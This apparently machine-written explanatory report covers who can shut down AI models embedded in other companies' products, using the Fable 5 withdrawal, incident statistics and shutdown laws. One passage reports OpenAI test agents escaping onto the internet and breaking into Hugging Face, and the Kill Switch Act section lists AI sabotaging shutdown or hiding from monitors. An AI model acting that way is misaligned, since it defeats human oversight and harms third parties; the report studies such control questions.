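# Shutting down AI models embedded in third-party products: what a real requirement would demand

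## What does it mean to shut down a model inside someone else's product?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, often reach users inside products built by other companies. A hospital may buy purchasing software, or a bank may buy a customer-service system, and the model inside may come from a firm with which the buyer has no contract. Lawmakers and customers increasingly want assurance that such a model will stop when it must. But "stop" can mean several different acts, and different organisations usually control them.

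### The chain from developer to customer

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The hosting provider is the organisation whose computers run it. This is sometimes the developer, sometimes a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), and sometimes the customer. The product maker builds a product on a model it did not train, and the customer is the organisation or person that uses the product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a longer chain that also includes data suppliers, model hubs and app stores, and notes that one company can fill several roles. The European Union's AI Act uses different names, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as model providers, system providers and deployers. These correspond roughly to developer, product maker and customer. The list has no separate category for the hosting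 provider, although the hosting provider often controls the servers.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. A developer that wants to keep the weights to itself can sell access through an API (application programming interface), an online address where other software sends requests. Each request carries a credential, often a secret string called a key, and the reply comes from computers that the product maker does not control.

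Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to suit it to a task. It typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite, and it produces a new set of weights that can keep running after the original stops. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as placing orders or changing files. The model only produces output. A surrounding program reads that output, carries out the action and sends the result back to the model for the next step. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of the power to halt machines, that the model and the program ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms.

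Most AI agents are built by a chain of organisations. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that almost all of them depend on a few models, and that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers run their own models. It concluded that no single organisation is clearly responsible for the whole chain.

### Five ways to embed a model

A shutdown point is a place in the chain where someone can stop operation, such as the serving computers, an access key or a tool's credentials. The available points depend on how the product maker obtained the model.

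| Way of embedding | Shutdown points | Who holds them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own API | Serving computers; the product maker's account and key; the product maker's program | Developer for the computers and accounts; product maker for its program and its use of the key |
| A cloud company's platform | Serving computers; the cloud account and its access rules; the product maker's program | Cloud company or developer for the computers, depending on the service; owner of the cloud account for the access rules; product maker for its program |
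| Licensed weights on a customer's machines | The machines; local accounts and network; the licence | Customer for everything physical; developer for the licence and future updates |
| Weights on a device | Power switch; the app or device software; the update channel; the app store | Device owner for the switch; product maker for software and updates; store operator for new downloads |
| Openly released weights and modified copies | Each machine that runs a copy; rented computing power; hubs that offer downloads | Whoever runs each copy; the cloud company that rents out the machine; the hub, for future downloads only |

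The developer has the most control over its own API. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared what AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document about their services, and rated an "off-switch" for running models as deployable today. The rating means only that a commercial component exists, and Ansari leaves its robustness to a separate analysis. The documents also describe different measures. Anthropic's policy describes slowing a customer's access, then suspending it, then ending it. OpenAI's deprecation page and the standard AWS and Google procedures cover retiring old models with notice to customers, rather than stopping a model in an emergency.

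When a model is sold through a cloud platform, the company that bills the customer may not be the one that can switch the model off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two services that sell the same models through AWS. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the computers that run the models, and AWS handles sign-in and billing. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates everything. Model developers cannot enter the Bedrock accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer that wanted its model off Bedrock within the hour would presumably have to ask AWS. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a third arrangement, in which Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's machines or its own, and the keys are kept in the customer's Microsoft cloud account.

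These routes also back each other up. Claude Platform on AWS uses a different pool of computers than Bedrock or Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic tells customers they can switch workloads between them when one fails. This is sensible protection against an outage, but it also means a product can keep running after any one route is shut down.

The developer's position is even weaker when the model runs on machines the customer controls. The best-known case is the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's model. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and no view into the technology after deployment, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a repost of a Wired article, adds that, according to an earlier filing, Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its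 cloud provider. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little control it had, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Still, the account fits what AWS says about Bedrock, and it comes from a court filing.

In such cases, the developer's remaining powers are mostly legal. Perez describes a California law under which a developer must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled the system's ability to label its output. Revocation obliges the licensee to stop using the system, but the system keeps running until the licensee complies.

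Developers have even less control over models that run on users' devices or have openly released weights. An update can disable a model on a phone only if the phone connects and installs it. When weights are open, even a cloud customer's controls over its own staff are incomplete. AWS warns that its recommended blocks on the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek do not cover copies that users import themselves or run directly on rented machines. Building an off-switch into the model does not solve the problem, because fine-tuning can remove it. Ansari rates off-switches inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner, though controls outside the model may survive better. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that authorities could still intervene where open models run at scale, because this takes specialised machines, typically in central clusters. That argument becomes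 weaker as capable models become small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

### Four things that "shut down" can mean

Someone who asks for a shutdown may want the model to stop computing, a particular user to lose access, an agent to lose its credentials, or actions already under way to halt. These happen in different places, and each can succeed while the others fail, though people often treat them as one event.

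The broadest way to shut down a model is to stop running it on the serving computers, so that they produce no further output. This affects every product that depends on those computers, including the harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because it could not sort users by nationality. Even after the model stops, the agent's program may continue to carry out instructions the model has already issued.

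Cutting off a user's access to a model leaves it running for everyone else, and sometimes the same user can still reach it another way. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it supplied directly to the coding tool Windsurf, as The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* reported that month. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) told Windsurf's users that some capacity remained through other hosting providers and that they could enter their own API keys. This was a commercial dispute, and nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to close these other routes, but a safety shutdown would have to find and close them all.

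On Bedrock, an account owner who deletes access to a model has not blocked it, because the next request creates the access again. AWS's *Request access to models* tells owners to add a rule that explicitly denies use. Temporary credentials typically last about an hour for access tokens on Microsoft's platform and up to 12 hours for short-term keys on Claude Platform on AWS. If an operator only stops issuing new credentials, existing ones may keep working for that long unless someone also withdraws the permission behind them.

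An agent also holds credentials for other systems, such as an ordering system, a mailbox or a database. Revoking them stops the agent from acting through those systems, but the model keeps running. Perez warns that the agent's program may then retry, pick another tool or send the task through a different channel.

Stopping what the agent has already set in motion is the hardest of the four, and none of the other three achieves it. Perez maps six sites at which someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the program's interfaces to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different parties control these sites, from the model's provider to the electricity utility, and interrupting the agent at any one of them doesn't stop everything. A program can start again on another server, and a power cut can corrupt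 the logs that investigators would need. No interruption recalls a message, reverses a payment or restores a changed record, a limit Perez calls the "blind spot of stop".

His map needs one correction for embedded models. He lists the model's provider as the typical controller of the model's servers, but on a platform like Bedrock those servers belong to the cloud company, so control is, if anything, more divided than his map shows.

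### An invented example: the hospital purchasing agent

A software company sells hospitals a purchasing agent that places orders with medical suppliers. This example is hypothetical, but Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that vendors already position agents to place reorders and automate back-office work. The software company is the product maker, and each hospital is a customer. The agent calls a developer's model through a cloud platform, and the cloud company operates the computers that run the model. One afternoon, a hospital runs low on saline and needs 400 bags.

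| What happens to the order | Shutdown point | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's stock system reports the shortage to the agent | The data feed and the agent's account in the hospital's systems | Hospital |
| The product maker's program picks up the task and writes a request for the model | The program and its server | Product maker; the company that rents out the server |
| The program sends the request to the cloud platform | The access credential and the rules behind it | Product maker, as owner of the cloud account; cloud company |
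| The model computes a reply that names a supplier and a quantity | The serving computers, their processors and their power | Cloud company; data centre and utility |
| The program writes a purchase order and puts it in a queue that empties at six o'clock | The queue, and any spending limit or human approval attached to it | Product maker; hospital, if the product gives it an approval step |
| At six the program signs in to the supplier's system and sends the order | The supplier credential | Hospital; supplier |
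| The supplier accepts the order, packs it and sends an invoice | Cancellation, and later refusal or return of the goods | Supplier, at the hospital's request |

The table does not list the developer in any row. The developer can ask the cloud company to withdraw the model, on whatever terms their contract provides, but it cannot carry out this order itself.

Suppose the model mistakenly writes 400 cases of twelve bags each, and a storekeeper notices at ten to six. If the cloud company stopped the serving computers then, no hospital could generate a new order through them, but the order for 4,800 bags would still go out at six. It would also go out if the product maker lost its access to the platform, and the program might keep running through a second route to the model. The hospital could block the order by revoking the supplier credential in time, but the agent would still have access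 to its other suppliers, and a program with access to email might send the order that way. Holding the queue would stop the order, but the model could repeat the mistake. After six, only the supplier could stop the delivery. Stopping everything would also cause a problem, because the hospital does need 400 bags of saline.

The storekeeper knows that something is wrong, and the developer could hardly have known it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues more generally that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is built into a particular agent with particular tools. But the hospital controls few of the points where the model can be shut down. For this reason, some customers have started asking for a contractual right to have a system stopped. Nikki Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, observes that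 customers cannot shut off systems that run on somebody else's premises. A contractual right helps only if the product maker can stop the model, in this case within ten minutes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that confidence in an off switch usually rests on the assumption that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Each part of that assumption is doubtful in the saline case, where only an overfull storeroom is at stake. A product maker could still truthfully tell the hospital that its agent has a kill switch, because almost any row of the table would support the claim. What must be true of the whole chain, and what must someone be able to check before anything goes wrong, for a product to count as having a shutdown capability?

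## How have shutdowns of AI systems gone in practice?

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers, three days after releasing them. The withdrawal affected products that other companies had built on Fable 5, and there is enough public evidence to time parts of it. It is probably the best test so far of whether anyone can shut down an embedded model.

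Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to general customers, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed that the finding justified the order.

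### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the government's letter arrived. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), both from services that copy companies' status pages, give the time of Anthropic's own notice. Pingoru, a third such service, kept the notice from AWS in *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute until a request failed.

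| Eastern time | Event | Time since the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5:21 pm | The government's letter reaches Anthropic | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 through Anthropic's website and coding tool | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
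| Just before 9:58 pm | Willison's script gets its last reply | 4 h 37 min |
| 9:59 pm | The script's next request fails | 4 h 38 min |

Willison therefore lost access more than an hour after Anthropic announced that it had suspended access. This is only one person's account, but the time fits Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reported that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Nobody has explained the gap. Anthropic may have cut customers off in batches or posted the notice early.

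The 4 hours and 38 minutes include the time Anthropic took to talk to officials and decide what to do, so they do not measure how fast it can stop a model. The technical change itself may have taken minutes, but Anthropic has not published how long it took or when it made the decision.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which retells the Axios account, presents the 90 minutes as a chance to act before the government imposed restrictions. On that reading, the 90 minutes were an ultimatum, and the later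 order had no such grace period. Fable 5 was still answering requests more than seven hours after the ultimatum expired, but this is not evidence that Anthropic was unable to comply in time, because the company was still contesting the demand. Perez notes that the government has not published the order, so outsiders cannot check what deadline it set, if any.

### What the withdrawal reached

On Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the computers, Anthropic had to ask for the shutdown. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried the same AWS statement that day. The 9:26 pm notice shows when AWS announced the request, but Bedrock may have started blocking access to the model at a different time. There seems to be no public record of even an announcement time for Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding products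 on 12 June, but its note doesn't give the time.

The cut also reached products whose makers had not yet acted. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that on 13 June people who selected Fable 5 in GitLab's chat tool got an error until GitLab removed the model. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records a 4:25 am Eastern post by Netlify, a web-hosting company, saying that requests through its gateway were failing. This inconvenienced their customers, but a shutdown should cut off a product's access to the model whether or not its maker has noticed the order, as this one did.

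It is less clear what happened to work already under way. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail, and Claude Marketplaces reported that new sessions switched to another model. Anthropic's statements do not mention running sessions. Willison's script sent separate one-word requests, so it could not show what happened to longer tasks. An agent halfway through a long task at 9:58 pm might have stopped at once or finished its current step, and nobody has published a log that would show which.

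It is also not public whether the servers stopped running the model. The script's last two successful requests each took four or five seconds, while the failed one took about one second and returned a message saying that Fable 5 was unavailable and suggesting Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The service appears to have rejected the request before it reached any model. Anthropic presumably kept a working copy of Fable 5, since it spent the next two weeks developing new safeguards for it. The public evidence therefore shows that customers lost access, which is only one meaning of "shut down".

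### How the models came back

Service returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services from 1 July and on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model worked on Bedrock in a test dated 1 July. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which gives no dates.

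The service returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies, which Anthropic had trained to catch the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged return, in which each step depends on evidence.

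### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic could be selective in other ways. It removed two models and left the rest running. According to Axios, it was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. Ansari found that the four providers he compared can control access by organisation, project or key and restrict the region in which a request is processed. None of these controls reveals a user's nationality. A French engineer working in Boston, for example, may use an American company's account from an American address. Embedding makes the problem worse because one product maker's key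 may carry requests from thousands of people who have no direct relationship with the developer.

An operator can stop a service selectively only by using distinctions that its systems already record. If the danger doesn't match those distinctions, the operator has to stop too much or too little. On the evening of the order, the operator had neither the government approval needed to give selected US organisations access nor the new classifier needed to block the reported technique. These narrower measures became available later in June.

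The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would help with another order of the same kind, but not with a hazard such as one faulty version of a purchasing agent, which calls for a record of which product sent each request. A coarse control can still be effective, but using it is disruptive. Anthropic says Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and whoever has to cut off that many at once has a strong reason to hesitate.

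### What companies document in advance

The June withdrawal fits poorly with the procedures that large providers describe. The off-switch entry in Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, covers slowing or suspending a customer's access, retiring a model version on a published timetable, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. Anthropic's withdrawal removed two model versions from everybody without notice, which falls somewhere between scheduled retirement and a platform shutdown. The closest match in the entry is a Google document on how Google gives and revokes consent to use designated models, including Claude Mythos and Fable.

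Ansari concludes that all four providers offer only part of the off-switch. He cites no procedure from any of them for shutting down the whole platform, and his entry includes no response times or test results for the other parts, so his "deployable" rating does not show that a shutdown would work in practice.

Documentation for the agents built on these models appears to be even thinner. Many of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) have no documented way to shut them down if they misbehave, according to a ZDNET article excerpted in beSpacific's *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*. The Index also found that for many business agents, it is unclear from public information whether anyone can monitor execution traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions.

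A company may have a good shutdown procedure that it keeps private, so missing documents do not prove that the control is missing. But a hospital choosing between two AI purchasing agents could not tell a private procedure from a nonexistent one. Missing traces of an agent's actions may matter more in an emergency, because whoever stops the agent has no easy way to find out which orders it had already sent.

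### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In June the developer knew exactly which models to withdraw, but a month later a company had to stop an intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, under test with reduced safeguards, escaped onto the open internet, and how 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down at its end, with no involvement from OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

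Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to see how typical such interventions are. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents under instructions fixed in advance. Both models received the same summary and up to eight reports per incident, and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had also fixed in advance, deciding some cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

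In 972 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from private decisions such as a developer's withdrawal, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch.

The 80% is not a failure rate for shutdowns, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm would seldom make the news. Perez also excludes withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, a distinction that can be hard to follow. He records no stop for a security robot that hit a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, although the mall docked its robots within days, but he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

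Perez classifies none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible in principle to stop. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, somebody would first have had to build the technology or create the legal authority to stop it. Perez classifies 506 of these as lacking authority and 126 as lacking technology. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts kept using it for years after researchers documented its errors and racial skew, and no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

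These counts are less reliable than the 80% figure. In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for the split between law and technology.

That split also depends heavily on one instruction to the models, which was to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited this instruction in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical instead, legal gaps would fall to 257 of 632, a minority. This test is harsher than any that Perez reports, and many of those cases probably do belong on the legal side. But the headline figure is mainly about deepfakes and similar harms, and has little to do with purchasing agents and other embedded products.

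The pattern reverses for physical harms and for agents. The table divides the same 632 incidents by type of harm and, separately, by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
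| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |

Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the models' labels matched less often on a system's independence than on what had stopped it. The same caution applies to his finding that someone stopped 32% of the agents but only 18% of the systems that just return an output. Still, the reversal is large, and it makes sense because a court can order a company to stop using a scoring program but can't halt a car that has failed to see a lorry.

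Perez's agents are also mostly machines that move. Of the 30 that lacked the technology for a stop, 15 are vehicles, eight are robots, one is another kind of system and just six are software agents. Only the software agents resemble the hospital's purchasing agent.

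## What do laws and bills require today?

The US government used an export-control order to stop Fable 5 in June 2026 because it had no general legal power to halt a running AI model. Legislators in several countries have tried to create such a power or to require that companies be able to stop a model. The same questions apply to each law or bill: whom it binds, what must stop, how fast and how reliably, how often anyone must test the shutdown, and what happens to products that depend on the model.

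### Seven binding provisions

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Seven contain a binding stop provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. He counted a provision if it let an authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required designers to build in the ability to halt.

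The count of seven out of forty understates how common such provisions are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that follow one pattern, and treating them as one entry would make the count seven out of 28. Several others are technical standards or company policies, which are seldom legally binding.

Only three of the seven binding instruments provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law. The other four provide ways to stop a service, a flow of content or a licence. California's act is included only because of its 96-hour rule on revoking licences. No instrument in force covers the servers that run a deployed system, the processors inside them or their power supply.

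### California drops the shutdown duty

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the capability for a "full shutdown" and write down the conditions for using it.

An early version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession or control of "a person", which could be anyone. An amendment replaced "a person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and excluded models supplied under a standard, non-negotiated licence. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this as a clarification but observed that it exempted openly released models, which nobody can shut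 down.

By June 2024 the definition was shorter. It covered the training run, the model and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", according to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes a later version, confirms that the duty did not cover copies other people run from released weights.

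The June text counted a copy of a model combined with other software as a derivative, so a model inside a hospital's purchasing product fell within the definition if the developer controlled that copy. A developer plainly controls the copies on its own servers, but it could have argued that it did not control copies on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS operates, and therefore had no duty for them. The bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers, but in the June version this applied only to customers training a covered model, not to those merely running one.

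Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the most expensive models and did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

The bill's successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure. A July 2025 committee amendment would have required large developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July, stresses that the amendment would not have required developers to have this ability. Developers who no longer controlled their models would have been exempt from the disclosure. The committee approved the bill the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

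The amendment did not make it into the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. That text lists ten subjects that a large developer's published safety framework must address, and shutdown is not one of them. The closest is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A second *SB 53* (2025) analysis, which the same committee prepared in September, explains that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. It mentions that they removed independent audits and simplified the disclosure rules, but gives no separate reason for dropping the shutdown item.

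SB 53 can still make a shutdown promise binding if a large developer includes the promise in its framework. The developer must comply with that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers therefore have a reason to leave shutdown out, since doing so avoids the obligation.

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report critical incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Perez points out that neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

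### The European Union's stop button

The EU AI Act has the best-known stop provision. Article 14(4)(e) applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems used in hiring and the safety components of some regulated products. The system's provider, usually the product maker, must design it so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The act does not define a safe state. The overseer works for the customer, and no public authority has the power to press the button. The hospital's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the provision might not apply to it.

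The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 26(5) also requires the customer to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions. The customer often sees the trouble first, as the storekeeper did in the saline example, but it can suspend only its own use, so every other hospital's agent would keep running. Perez adds that the provider writes the instructions and that the act gives the customer no independent way to discover the risk.

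Responsibility can also pass from one company to another. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show that the system complies with the act. Perez concludes that the duty to act can pass to the party less able to stop the system. The developer keeps its separate obligations for the underlying general-purpose model.

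Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act is the only binding provision in Perez's survey that applies directly to such a model. The European Commission may require the model's developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The postponement for high-risk systems does not affect this power, which is probably the act's most useful tool for an embedded model. But the act sets out no procedure for passing a recall from the developer through cloud companies and product makers to the customer. It mostly specifies who must notify whom, and it does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

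The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds a voluntary commitment. Under Measure 4.2, developers that sign the code agree to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the act only allows a minister to recommend that companies build the function, so an agency could ask a company to use a switch that the company was never required to install. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. It also funds research into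 how to implement the emergency shutdown.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns duties to more parties in the supply chain. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, while customers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete national allocation of responsibility in his survey.

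The Chinese rules mainly concern content and consumer services. A 2023 regulation requires providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content. A 2026 regulation on human-like chat services requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In October, Perez recorded that it had gone to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

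Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers, but the text that it published, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is wider. It binds a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a system that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

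A covered system is one whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These conditions could cover a cloud company that runs another firm's model, and perhaps a very large product maker. For embedded models, this improves on SB 1047 because the company that operates the servers would have its own duty to be able to stop them. The firm that sells the hospital its purchasing agent would almost certainly earn too little to be covered.

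The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to issue a rule requiring four capabilities: to stop inference (running the model to produce output); to cut off users' access; to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use; and to "shut down" the technology. The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. It also does not mention revoking an agent's credentials for other systems or halting actions already under way. In the saline example, the order for 4,800 bags would still go out at six o'clock even if the company had all four capabilities.

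The Secretary must also consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it, shutting it down, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. No other text discussed here suggests moving dependent products to something else, but the Secretary would only have to consider that step. The Secretary must also weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do.

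An emergency order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
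- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 withdrawal and the intrusion at Hugging Face. The bill fits the Fable 5 case badly, because it covers a human user's bypass of a model's safeguards only if one of the listed incidents follows. The government would probably still have needed its export-control powers. The bill fits the Hugging Face intrusion better, but lawyers could argue over whether its testing exception still applied once the agents had escaped.

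After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the operating data it records), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. No other text discussed here requires the government to check that a stop has worked. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

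Another clause weakens these penalties. The bill does not count a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown failed during an emergency could argue that it owed no penalty, provided it repaired the fault in that time.

### How fast, and how reliably?

Most of these texts contain some word or number about time. The table sets out what has to happen within each limit.

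| Text | Time limit | What must happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Promptly" | The developer can carry out a full shutdown |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer reports the incident |
| California AI Transparency Act | 96 hours | The developer revokes a licence |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | "Immediately" | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a high-risk system that breaks the rules |
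| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | "Without undue delay" | The customer informs the provider and the authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 79(2) | At most 15 working days | The operator corrects, withdraws or recalls a system that presents a risk, on an authority's order |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | None | The recipient complies unless it has good cause |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | "Promptly" | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall the system |
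| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | "As soon as practicable" | The company preserves records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied |

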